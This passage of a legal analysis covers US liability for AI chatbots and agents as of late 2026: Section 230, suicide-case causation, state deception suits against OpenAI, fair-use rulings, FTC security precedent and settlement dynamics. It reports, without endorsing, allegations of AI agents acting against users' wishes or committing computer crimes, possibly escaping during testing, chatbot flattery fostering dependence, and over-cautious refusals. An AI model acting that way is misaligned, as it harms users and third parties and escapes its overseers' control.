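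Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that Section 230 does not apply to what ChatGPT writes because OpenAI is the publisher. This is probably the better view. The main complication is that the user's prompt also shapes the answer. The law professor Eric Goldman suggests in *Generative AI Is Doomed*, a research paper quoted by Reason, that the law might come to treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators", a status without clear precedent. In *Garcia*, Conway declined to resolve defenses that rested on treating the defendants as publishers, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. No appeals court appears to have ruled on whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own words.

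### Duty and causation

Courts lean toward finding that a chatbot developer owes its users a duty of care. Quinn Emanuel reads *Garcia* as holding that the defendants plausibly owed one, because the risks of a chatbot that imitates a person were foreseeable. Plausibility is the test on a motion to dismiss, and a finding of duty still leaves the standard of care undecided. A company that accepts the ruling still doesn't know whether being careful with a lonely teenager means checking ages, offering a crisis hotline or ending the conversation.

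A duty to people who never used the chatbot is harder to establish, since tort law traditionally doesn't require anyone to control a stranger's conduct. One exception is in California, where a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Plaintiffs can argue that a chatbot company with similar knowledge should do the same. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the Florida State suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

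A company's claim of ignorance is weaker once someone has warned it about a danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, fearing that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing in May and to give her lawyers his chat logs. A temporary order like this keeps things as they are while the court considers the case, so it is poor authority for a general duty to third parties.

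Courts may also limit who can sue. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims that four school districts had brought against social media companies over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The companies did not make chatbots, but an institution seeking to recover its costs from an AI developer would have to explain why its claim is different.

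To prove causation in a suicide case, the family must show that the chatbot made a real difference and overcome the traditional view that suicide is a person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation. Courts have made exceptions, for instance when the defendant's wrong produced the mental state that led to the death or when the person was in the defendant's care. OpenAI's defense in *Raine* fits the traditional view. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports the company's argument that Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions.

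The newer complaints seem to anticipate this defense. Charbel Habib sued in October 2026 over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. His lawyers say the boy had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause (Tech Justice Law, 2026). They argue, in effect, that only the chatbot could explain his death. Habib told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (Aristotle's term for a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions.

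Few earlier suicide cases had a written record like these chat logs. The logs may help either side, because a jury can see both what the chatbot wrote and what the user was already thinking when he opened the conversation. Families of people with a long history of illness will find causation harder to prove than Habib will. How judges instruct juries on causation will matter a great deal to developers because, in Calfee and Craswell's analysis, the treatment of causation helps determine whether a firm takes too much care or too little.

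### The state suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have avoided much of this difficulty. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14, shortly after a large settlement between the states and Meta over teenagers' use of social media. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these eight suits share the same outside lawyers and long identical passages, although each state filed in its own court.

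The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were harmful. Their examples of harm are encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice, feeding delusions and giving poor tax advice. They describe some models' flattery and imitation of human feeling as a way to keep users dependent. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. The day before, a mother and her two children had filed a proposed federal class action based on the same accusation.

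A state that sues over deceptive marketing must show that the company made misleading claims, but it doesn't usually have to prove that the product caused a particular death. It can use the company's public statements and internal warnings as evidence. OpenAI may therefore find the state suits harder to defend against than the families' suits, even though the families' losses are greater. The First Amendment also helps OpenAI less in the state suits, because it gives misleading commercial claims little protection.

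So far these are only complaints, and courts in the nine states could interpret their consumer-protection statutes differently. Even so, in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Calvert (2026) expects Florida's suit to give other plaintiffs a model to follow and lawmakers a list of practices to consider banning, whether or not Florida wins.

### Training data and fair use

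Copyright cases have gone further than injury cases. *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026), from the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, listed about 113 American suits in May 2026. The central issue in most of them is fair use, a defense that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Copying that serves a new purpose is "transformative", which favors the defendant.

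*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* produced the first answer. Ross built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from court opinions. The contractor took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. The finished tool showed users only passages from the opinions.

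In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas left most of the dispute between Thomson Reuters and Ross to a jury. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters, as Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* recounts. He found that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the amount of copying favored Ross because none of the headnotes reached the public, but the harm to Westlaw's business and to its chances of licensing its data outweighed that. A company could hardly have predicted the result, since the judge himself had first reached a different conclusion.

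Two judges in San Francisco then ruled on training language models on books, within two days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use, as was scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but only because the thirteen authors who sued had offered too little evidence of market harm. He thought that training on books without permission would be illegal in most cases. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, sums up *Kadrey* as a case in which training is usually not fair use but Meta won because its opponents' lawyers did a poor job.

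The judges' reasoning conflicts on three matters that a developer needs to know about:

- **Competition from new works.** Alsup compared a model that learns from books to a child who learns to write from them, and saw no harm that copyright law recognizes in the books that might result. Chhabria rejected the comparison. A model can flood the market with competing books, he wrote, and authors who prove this should often win.
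- **Pirated copies.** Alsup judged the building of a pirated library separately from the training. Chhabria considered Meta's downloads together with their purpose, which was to train a model.
- **Lost license fees.** Bibas counted harm to a potential market for training data against Ross. Neither San Francisco judge would count it, because an owner can claim such fees only if the law already requires a license.

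Only *Ross* has reached an appeals court on these questions. Anthropic settled, and by July 2026 nobody had appealed the fair use ruling in *Kadrey*, which still faced a trial on other issues, according to Contreras. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit affirmed Bibas's decision in *Ross*. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) concluded that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's copying was not fair use, because Ross used them for a highly similar purpose to become a direct competitor. She called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's AI did not generate new text.

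Some commentators have read the decision more broadly than the court stated it. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reported that training is now unfair wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court's own summary of its holding rests on direct competition and similar purpose, so a developer shouldn't rely on Mills's broader reading. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, takes the view stated in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. On the other side, Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court's treatment of "merger", the principle that copyright does not protect an idea's wording when there are very few ways to express it.

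Only some of the differences between *Ross* and the chatbot cases favor the developers. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, points out that Ross competed more directly with the copyright owner, used non-generative AI and copied summaries of low creativity. The first two differences make a chatbot easier to defend, but the third makes it harder because novels get more protection than headnotes.

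Market evidence may be the best guide to how the next case will come out. In April 2026 the Third Circuit found that UpCodes, a searchable database of building codes, had probably made fair use of standards that it republished word for word. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* attributes the decision to the owner's failure to prove that UpCodes had taken its market. The writers who sued in *Kadrey* lost for much the same reason. Thomson Reuters, by contrast, could show that some law firms had switched from Westlaw to Ross.

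The Third Circuit's ruling binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but not those in California or New York, where many of the largest suits are pending. The ruling may not stand, because Ross asked the full court in November to rehear the case, as Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reported. Copyright lawyers still expect litigants to test its reasoning against generative AI almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. New York is a likely place for that test because the court there had scheduled summary judgment on fair use in the OpenAI cases for August 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026) described a developing judicial consensus that training a general-purpose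 model is highly transformative, which favors developers on one of the four fair use factors, but it also reported sharp disagreement on other issues.

### The Anthropic settlement

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a class-action trial brought by copyright owners over pirated books. Federal law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, so with roughly 480,000 works at stake, the theoretical maximum was about $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work, and to destroy the pirated files. Mills reports that the court approved the deal in July 2026.

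The settlement ended the class members' claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books. It gave Anthropic no license for future training and left authors free to sue if a model reproduces their work. It also means no appeals court will review Alsup's fair use ruling in that case. Copyright owners outside the class can still sue, and VandeHei and Allen report that music publishers and news organizations now want payment too.

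Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is a better benchmark for piracy than for training on unlicensed material, which is how Mills describes it, because Judge Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on the training itself. Developers that downloaded books from pirate sites have good reason to set money aside, even though Judge Chhabria viewed Meta's downloads more favorably. Those that bought their books have little reason to treat $3,000 a title as the price of training on them.

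### Agents that damage third parties

An AI agent carries out tasks, such as running code or moving money, and can injure people who have no dealings with its maker. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October allege that its "rogue" agents commit computer crimes or act against their users' wishes. They cite the company's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Iowa added a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

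Consumer-protection law is poorly suited to harm such as an AI agent breaking into a business's servers. The developer's advertising did not mislead the business, which may never have been the developer's customer. A tort claim would be more natural, but it would raise several questions that no court appears to have decided.

If the agent escaped during an internal test, product liability may not apply because the developer had not sold anything. Anyone harmed could sue for negligence, but courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial loss. An employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work, but software is not a legal person, and a court would have to decide whether it can commit a wrong. Laws against hacking usually require intent, and it is unclear whose intent would count.

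Ramakrishnan proposes that courts change negligence law in two ways. The first would extend a developer's duty to cover financial and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. The second would let a jury infer carelessness, without further proof, when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort. Courts have long allowed a similar inference when a product plainly malfunctions. If courts adopted the second change, a developer could no longer count on keeping a case from a jury because the victim can't find the mistake in its training process.

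It is also unclear how courts would divide liability between the developer of an AI agent and the business that deployed it. VandeHei and Allen expect corporate users to face substantial penalties even when they meant no harm. That forecast is uncertain but reasonable under ordinary negligence principles, since a business must supervise the tools it uses.

### Where each question stood in December 2026

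| Question | Best current answer | Authority | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a consumer chatbot a product? | Leaning yes for design, no for ideas it expresses | *Garcia*, motion to dismiss | Low to moderate |
| Is its output protected speech? | Open; the defense did not end *Garcia* early | *Garcia*, motion to dismiss | Low |
| Does Section 230 cover its output? | Leaning no for text the AI writes; leaning yes for AI that only moderates | Trial-court rulings in California; scholars' opinion | Moderate |
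| Does the developer owe users a duty of care? | Leaning yes, with the standard of care undefined | *Garcia*, motion to dismiss | Moderate |
| Does it owe outsiders a duty? | Open, and harder for plaintiffs | Pending motion in the Florida State case | Low |
| Is it legally responsible for a user's suicide? | Open; depends on the evidence in each case | Complaints and OpenAI's answer in *Raine* | Low |
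| Did OpenAI deceive consumers about safety? | Open | Nine state complaints | Low |
| Is training a chatbot on lawfully bought books fair use? | Leaning yes, unless owners prove market harm | *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, summary judgment | Moderate |
| May a developer keep a library of pirated books? | Leaning no | *Bartz*, summary judgment, then settlement | Moderate to high |
| May a developer copy a rival's material to train a directly competing, non-generative tool? | No; settled in three states unless the full court rehears the case | *Ross*, appellate decision | High there, moderate elsewhere |
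| Who pays when an agent damages a third party? | Open | State complaints only | Very low |

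## How technology firms comply while the case law is unsettled

A company that sells a chatbot today can't wait for the courts to settle the law before deciding how to comply. It can change or withdraw the product, copy what careful competitors do, buy a license, pass the risk to someone else, limit what its employees write down, or carry on and defend itself in court. Large companies often do several of these at once. The longest record of compliance under unsettled law is in data security, where American technology companies have spent more than twenty years trying to learn what the Federal Trade Commission means by "reasonable" security. For most industries, the agency has never written a rule on it.

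### Copying the settlements

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In the late 1990s it began to pursue companies that broke the promises in their own privacy policies. Later it also pursued companies for poor security, whether or not they had broken a promise. Nearly all of these companies settled. In a typical settlement, the company admits no liability but agrees to run a security program, undergo outside assessments and keep records for years.

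Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, argue that the FTC's privacy settlements work like case law even though judges decided almost none of the disputes. Privacy lawyers study the settlements closely, and over time the standards in them have become specific enough to resemble rules.

A lawyer at another company could easily turn the FTC's 2006 complaint against CardSystems, a payment processor, into a checklist. The FTC accused CardSystems of keeping card data in a vulnerable form for up to 30 days, using weak passwords, ignoring cheap defenses against well-known attacks, failing to restrict connections among its computers and to the internet, and failing to watch for intruders. But the FTC usually alleges that such failures were unreasonable "taken together", so the lawyer can't tell which of them would have been enough. The safe advice is to fix everything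 on the list, including items that may not be worth the money.

The checklist also dates quickly. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, counts only 47 cases in twenty years in which the FTC could explain what reasonable security was. A company that reads settlements learns what other companies agreed to under pressure. Semendyai (2016), a student note on the FTC's approach, disputes Solove and Hartzog's view that settlements give companies fair notice of the law.

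### Fighting: Wyndham and LabMD

The hotel company Wyndham refused to settle with the Federal Trade Commission over its data security. Hackers had broken into its systems three times and stolen data on hundreds of thousands of customers, which led to $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, according to Justia's *Fed. Trade Comm’n v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp* (2015). Wyndham argued that nobody had told it which security measures the law required.

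The Third Circuit (2015) rejected Wyndham's fair-notice argument, partly because of how the company had argued its case. When a court defers to an agency's reading of the law, a company is entitled to know that reading with "ascertainable certainty", since an agency may choose a stricter reading than a court would and may change it after an election. But Wyndham had repeatedly argued that the FTC had issued nothing that deserved deference. The court therefore interpreted the statute itself, so Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant. A civil statute on business conduct fails that test only if it is so vague that it sets no standard at all.

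Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. In *FTC v. Wyndham*, the court called this a cost-benefit test and held that a company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court *could* find its conduct unlawful. Wyndham allegedly had no firewall at critical points and no encryption on some customer files, and the judges thought it could hardly claim surprise after the second break-in. They did not decide whether Wyndham had broken the law, and the company settled in December 2015 without paying a fine.

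Lawyers can also learn from the opinion which FTC documents to read. The judges found the FTC's complaints useful because they show what the commissioners consider unlawful, and gave some weight to a 2007 FTC guidebook. They thought the settlement orders "of little use" because each order sets one company's future duties. This counts against Solove and Hartzog's argument less than it appears to, since the FTC publishes the complaint and the order together. The judges conceded that it might have been unfair to expect a company to consult any of these documents in 2008, but a company today would struggle to make that argument. It would probably also find it harder to claim the stronger form of notice, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

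LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, fought for longer and won. LimeWire, a file-sharing program installed on its billing manager's computer against company policy, exposed a file with personal details of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a security firm, found the file and tried to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file. The FTC filed its complaint in 2013. The agency's administrative judge dismissed it for lack of proof that consumers had suffered or were likely to suffer substantial injury. The commissioners reversed him and ordered LabMD to maintain a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information and to have outsiders assess it every two years for twenty years.

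In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out the order in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*. Judge Tjoflat assumed for the sake of argument that the security failures were unlawful and asked how anyone could enforce the order. If the FTC later complained that LabMD's program lacked some measure, x, its expert would say that a reasonable program needs x, and LabMD's expert would disagree. The judge could not tell from the order who was right. If the judge added x anyway, the FTC could return to ask for y and then z, until the court was managing the business. An order to keep employees from installing unauthorized programs might have survived.

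Truth on the Market's *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go* (2020) describes this ruling as holding that the FTC's orders were unconstitutionally vague, but Tjoflat did not decide the constitutional question of fair notice. The two appeals rulings are compatible because the FTC may accuse a company of failing to meet a vague standard, as it did with Wyndham, but may not simply order the company to meet that standard in future.

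LabMD gained little from its victory because it had already gone out of business, and other companies then faced stricter settlements. *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020), a statement by the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, says that orders now name specific safeguards, such as yearly training, access controls, software patching and encryption. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Takes Tougher Data Security Stance After LabMD Fight* (2019) reported that new settlements also required senior officers to certify compliance every year. Truth on the Market still objects that neither the complaints nor the orders contain any legal analysis. Companies outside these cases can therefore see more clearly what the FTC wants, but they still can't tell from the documents why the law requires it.

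### Procedures that pass for compliance

A firm can easily show a court a written program, a responsible officer and a regular outside assessment, but these do not necessarily make data safer. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied the same problem in employment law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), which examined how several hundred American employers had responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination without defining it precisely. Many created equal-opportunity offices and written rules, which showed attention to the law while leaving managers much of their old freedom.

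Judges then began to treat those structures as evidence of compliance. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) analyzed 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that courts increasingly deferred to such structures, often without asking whether they worked. The opinions show how an industry can help write the standard by which courts later judge it, but they can't show how many of the deferential rulings were wrong, since some of the employers may have treated their workers fairly.

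AI developers have similar reasons to build visible procedures. As Ramakrishnan points out, a company's general counsel can tell management under a negligence rule that following best practices for testing and safeguards will give it some protection in court, an argument that isn't available under strict liability. A negligence rule therefore gives safety staff more influence, but it also rewards safety processes that mainly produce documentation.

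The states suing OpenAI are trying to use the company's visible safety measures against it. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states accuse it of putting up a façade of safety that included its nonprofit status, an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research, and the age ratings on its app. They add that users can easily get around some of its guardrails. If courts accept this theory, advertising a weak safeguard could be worse for a company than having one and never mentioning it.

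### Changing the product

Character Technologies announced new safety features, including a pop-up that directs users to a suicide hotline, around the time Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024. A year later it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued it. The timing suggests the suits influenced these changes, though legislators and journalists were also pressing both companies.

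Such changes lose users and take engineering time, and they may not end the legal exposure, since several of the ChatGPT death cases concern adults. A fix can also become evidence against the company that made it. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove earlier carelessness, because that would discourage repairs. But the California Supreme Court held in 1974 that the state's version of this rule doesn't cover strict product liability, which is one of the Raines' claims. Their lawyers could try to use the parental controls to show that a safer ChatGPT was feasible all along.

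Critics of litigation worry that companies will make changes that protect them in court and help nobody else. The best measurements of this behavior come from medicine, where doctors may order tests mainly to protect themselves from malpractice suits. Kessler and the economist Mark McClellan's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996) examined elderly Medicare patients hospitalized for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. It compared states that had passed direct limits on liability, such as caps on damages, with states that had not. The limits reduced hospital spending on these patients by 5 to 9 percent within three to five years, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. However, states that limit liability may differ from others in ways the comparison does not account for.

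Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, make a cleaner comparison using the US Military Health System. Active-duty soldiers can't sue over treatment in a military hospital. Their families can, and everyone, including soldiers, can sue over treatment in a civilian hospital. When the military closed hospitals on some bases, soldiers moved to civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. Using these differences, they estimate that immunity from suits lowers inpatient spending by 5 percent with no measurable harm to patients, though they call the evidence "suggestive".

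Much of the saving seems to come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to an interview about the study *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*. The interview also describes the effect on national health spending as limited. RevCycleIntelligence, a trade publication, contrasts the 5 percent with a 2009 Congressional Budget Office projection that a package of strong liability reforms would save 0.3 percent by reducing defensive medicine. The figures measure different things, because patients can still sue under damage caps but not under immunity.

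The direction of these results probably applies to software better than their size does. Both studies compare more liability with less, rather than vague law with clear law, so they can't show how much of the caution comes from uncertainty. A software company should also be less defensive than a doctor, because a hospital can often bill for an unnecessary scan, while a chatbot that refuses a harmless question earns nothing and annoys a customer. But a developer that makes its model more cautious changes the answers of every user at once, whereas a doctor decides one patient at a time. Nobody has counted the useful answers that chatbots withhold for legal reasons, so there is no software equivalent of the 5 percent.

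### Buying a license

A company that doesn't know whether it needs permission to use copyrighted work can pay for a license anyway. In May 2024 OpenAI agreed to license articles from News Corp. The *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. For a company facing large statutory damages, a license may be cheaper than having a court decide whether the copying was fair use.

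*Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (Gibson, 2007) describes how copyright can expand over time without any judge or legislator deciding that it should. Copyright law is vague at its edges and the penalties are severe, so cautious companies buy licenses they may not need. Courts deciding fair use then ask whether the copying harmed the market for the work, and that market can include licenses. As more companies buy licenses, an owner can more easily show that an unlicensed copier took away a sale. Licenses bought out of caution become evidence that the law requires them, which gives the next company even more reason to buy one.

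Courts can count the availability of a license against a firm that copied without one. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit held that an oil company's researchers had infringed copyright by photocopying journal articles, partly because publishers had by then set up a clearinghouse that sold permission to copy.

The judges in the AI training cases are split on whether lost license fees count as market harm. Where those fees count, developers who sign licensing deals weaken their own fair use defense and their competitors', because the deals are evidence of a market for training licenses. The effect may be small if a license buys more than permission, such as clean archives, daily updates or the right to display articles, and a careful contract would specify what the payment covers. Even so, a startup that can't afford a $250 million license has reason to worry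 about the deals its largest competitor signs.

### Shifting the risk by contract

Suits over website chat windows show how much, and how little, a contract can do. California's wiretap law dates from 1967 and lets people sue for $5,000 per violation without proving any loss. Many online shops run their chat windows on software from an outside vendor. Plaintiffs argue that the vendor is eavesdropping on a conversation between the shopper and the shop. At $5,000 each, ten thousand chats would come to $50 million, so even a shop with a good defense may prefer to settle. (Suits under Illinois's biometric privacy law rest on similar arithmetic.)

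A party to a conversation can't eavesdrop on it, so the usual dispute is whether the vendor is more like a tape recorder used by the company or a third party listening in. Some judges ask whether the vendor used the conversation for its own purposes, and others ask only whether it could have. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), which concerned an AI tool for customer-service calls, a federal judge in San Francisco applied the second test and let the suit proceed. The same year, the Ninth Circuit ruled for the shoe company Converse in a suit over its website chat, but the opinion was unpublished and doesn't bind later courts. In an October 2025 ruling on a website tracking tool, Judge Chhabria called the statute's language "a total mess" and urged the legislature to rewrite it.

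Shops can respond cheaply by asking for consent before the chat opens. Their contracts can also forbid the vendor to use the transcripts and require it to cover any legal costs. The ban on using transcripts should help under the stricter test for plaintiffs, but it may not help where a judge asks only what the vendor's technology could do. The promise to cover legal costs is useful only to the extent that the vendor can pay, and a small AI company may have very little money.

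### Insurance

An insurer has more money than a small vendor, and it may also make its customers safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) explains that insurers can inspect a company, charge it more if it takes risks, or refuse to cover it until it takes precautions. But a company that no longer bears its own losses has less reason to avoid them, a problem called moral hazard. Insurers have also sometimes underpriced risks to win business, and some have encouraged customers to meet requirements only on paper or to hide information.

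Trout expects insurance to improve safety most for catastrophes that harm people other than the customer, because customers already punish companies for bad products. He proposes that the government require leading AI developers to insure against such catastrophes, ideally through one specialized insurer that the developers own together. He concedes that the market is unlikely to produce this arrangement by itself. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which did not fund the research.

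Other insurers have moved to limit their coverage of AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional clauses for January 2026 that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A business that deploys a chatbot can no longer assume that its general liability policy covers harm the chatbot causes.

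Neither a contract nor an insurance policy is likely to cover an enormous loss. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing a judgment it can't pay may take even greater risks while the case is pending, because it would go bankrupt anyway unless those risks earned enough for it to survive.

### Controlling what the company writes down

Ramakrishnan also argues that liability discourages developers from studying the dangers of their own products. Suppose the company in the widow's case had tested its chatbot on messages about chest pain and found that it often reassured people who needed an ambulance. Her lawyers would obtain the results in discovery and could use them to help prove causation and to show that the company knew of the danger, which could bring punitive damages. If the company had never run the test, her lawyers would have less evidence.

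Market pressure already gives companies some reason not to look for problems with their products, and makers of toxic substances faced the same incentive long before AI. Ramakrishnan considers the incentive more serious in AI because society depends on a few developers to discover what their systems can do. Because victims must prove causation, a riskier release can also lower a developer's chance of being held liable. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs that might link the model to a cyberattack. If it lets anyone download the model, victims may never prove which model the attacker used. Negligence law partly offsets this advantage, since a jury can find that choosing the riskier release was itself careless.

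There is some evidence from data security that lawyers suppress useful records. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with people who respond to data breaches. It found that lawyers often direct the investigation to keep it confidential, and sometimes tell the investigators not to write a final report. This reduces what the company has to hand over in a lawsuit, but it also makes it harder for the company's engineers to learn from the breach.

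VandeHei and Allen apply the same worry to public statements. AI executives have warned loudly about their own technology, and a plaintiff's lawyer could read those warnings to a jury as proof that the harm was foreseeable. VandeHei and Allen expect general counsels to push for less candor, though they name no company that has already toned down its warnings. The legal danger of broad warnings is easy to exaggerate. A speech about the risks of superintelligence is weak evidence that a company foresaw bad advice on chest pain, especially compared with an internal test of that advice.

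Companies also take a legal risk if they don't test their models or disclose the dangers, because a jury may find it careless not to test, and product liability covers failure to warn. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer answered a suit over a model's dangerous behavior by claiming that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. He thinks such a defense would invite punitive damages. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable care, and they need records to support that argument. In *Raine*, OpenAI relies on its mental-health testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, and on the safety scorecard it published. The Raines allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Both sides need the testing record to make their case, and a company without one would leave the jury with only the plaintiffs' account.

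The states suing OpenAI use against the company both its admissions about the Hugging Face incident and its reassurances about safety. Their main accusation is that OpenAI deceived the public about safety, and a company can't avoid that accusation by studying its products less.

Destroying records is riskier still, because a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve the evidence. Google let employees turn off the history in its internal chat system, so that messages disappeared after a day. In 2023 James Donato, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that Google had failed in its duty to preserve the messages. He later told the jury in Epic Games's antitrust suit that jurors could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google. The jury found for Epic, though the instruction's effect on the verdict is unknown.

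For a single company, the most dangerous document is probably a test result that nobody acted on. A record of the test, the fix, and the reasons for accepting any remaining risk is at least as useful to the defense as to the plaintiff. Keeping such records doesn't resolve Ramakrishnan's concern, because a company can still decide not to run the test. He suggests that legislatures could raise damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose the harm they cause, or that don't hire independent evaluators. He doubts this would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt. California and New York have begun to do so by requiring frontier developers to adopt safety protocols against certain catastrophic harms, but these requirements don't cover the harm from a wrong answer about chest pain.

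## How mass lawsuits become rules for an industry

The first detailed rules on everyday chatbot harms may well come from a settlement. Settlements imposed new rules on American cigarette makers, diesel-engine makers and, in August 2026, Meta.

### From many claims to one rulebook

Mass litigation usually starts with a few expensive suits. The first lawyers to sue an industry have to find experts, work out a legal theory and survive a motion to dismiss. Other lawyers can then copy the complaint cheaply and advertise for clients. When a court puts the claims before one judge, the company hands over its documents once for all of them, so a single damaging memo strengthens every claim. A handful of test trials then helps both sides estimate what the remaining claims are worth.

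Suppose 5,000 people each sue a company for $1 million, and its lawyers put the chance of losing any one claim at 10 percent. Each claim would cost the company $100,000 on average, apart from legal fees. If 5,000 juries decided independently, the company would lose about 500 cases, and almost certainly between 430 and 570, so it could budget about $500 million.

But the claims may all depend on one question, such as whether the product can cause the injury. If one ruling decides that question for every claim, the company has a 90 percent chance of paying nothing and a 10 percent chance of owing $5 billion. Its average loss is still $500 million. But a company worth $4 billion would not survive a $5 billion loss, so its managers might well pay $700 million to settle. That comes to $140,000 a claim, for claims that the company would probably have won. Calfee and Craswell's risk-neutral firm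 would pay the extra $200 million only to save legal fees.

The results of test trials change how much the company expects to pay. If it loses the first two and its lawyers raise their estimate of the chance of losing from 10 to 30 percent, the expected cost triples to $1.5 billion.

Joining claims also helps people whose claims are good. No lawyer would spend $2 million to prove a design defect for one client with a $1 million injury, but 5,000 clients can share the cost.

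Companies make promises about their future conduct when they negotiate a settlement. A state that sues usually wants the company to change its product, and the company may find that this costs less than paying a larger settlement, especially if its rivals have to make the same change. The two sides write the promises into a consent judgment, a court order whose terms they have agreed on. If the company later breaks a promise, the state can go back to the judge without proving that the original conduct was illegal.

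Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak argue in *Choosing How to Regulate* that the government can regulate through mass lawsuits only if the industry is concentrated enough for suits against a few companies to stand in for a rule that binds everyone. The government also needs enough leverage to stop the companies from holding out together. They don't count the 1990s suits over lead paint in homes as regulation, because the law already banned the paint and there was no future conduct to control.

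### The 1998 tobacco settlement

Smokers brought more than 800 claims against cigarette companies in the forty years to 1994. Only two won at trial, and both lost on appeal, largely because smokers had chosen to smoke. In 1994, Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for poor people. The companies couldn't blame the state for smoking. More than 40 states eventually brought such suits.

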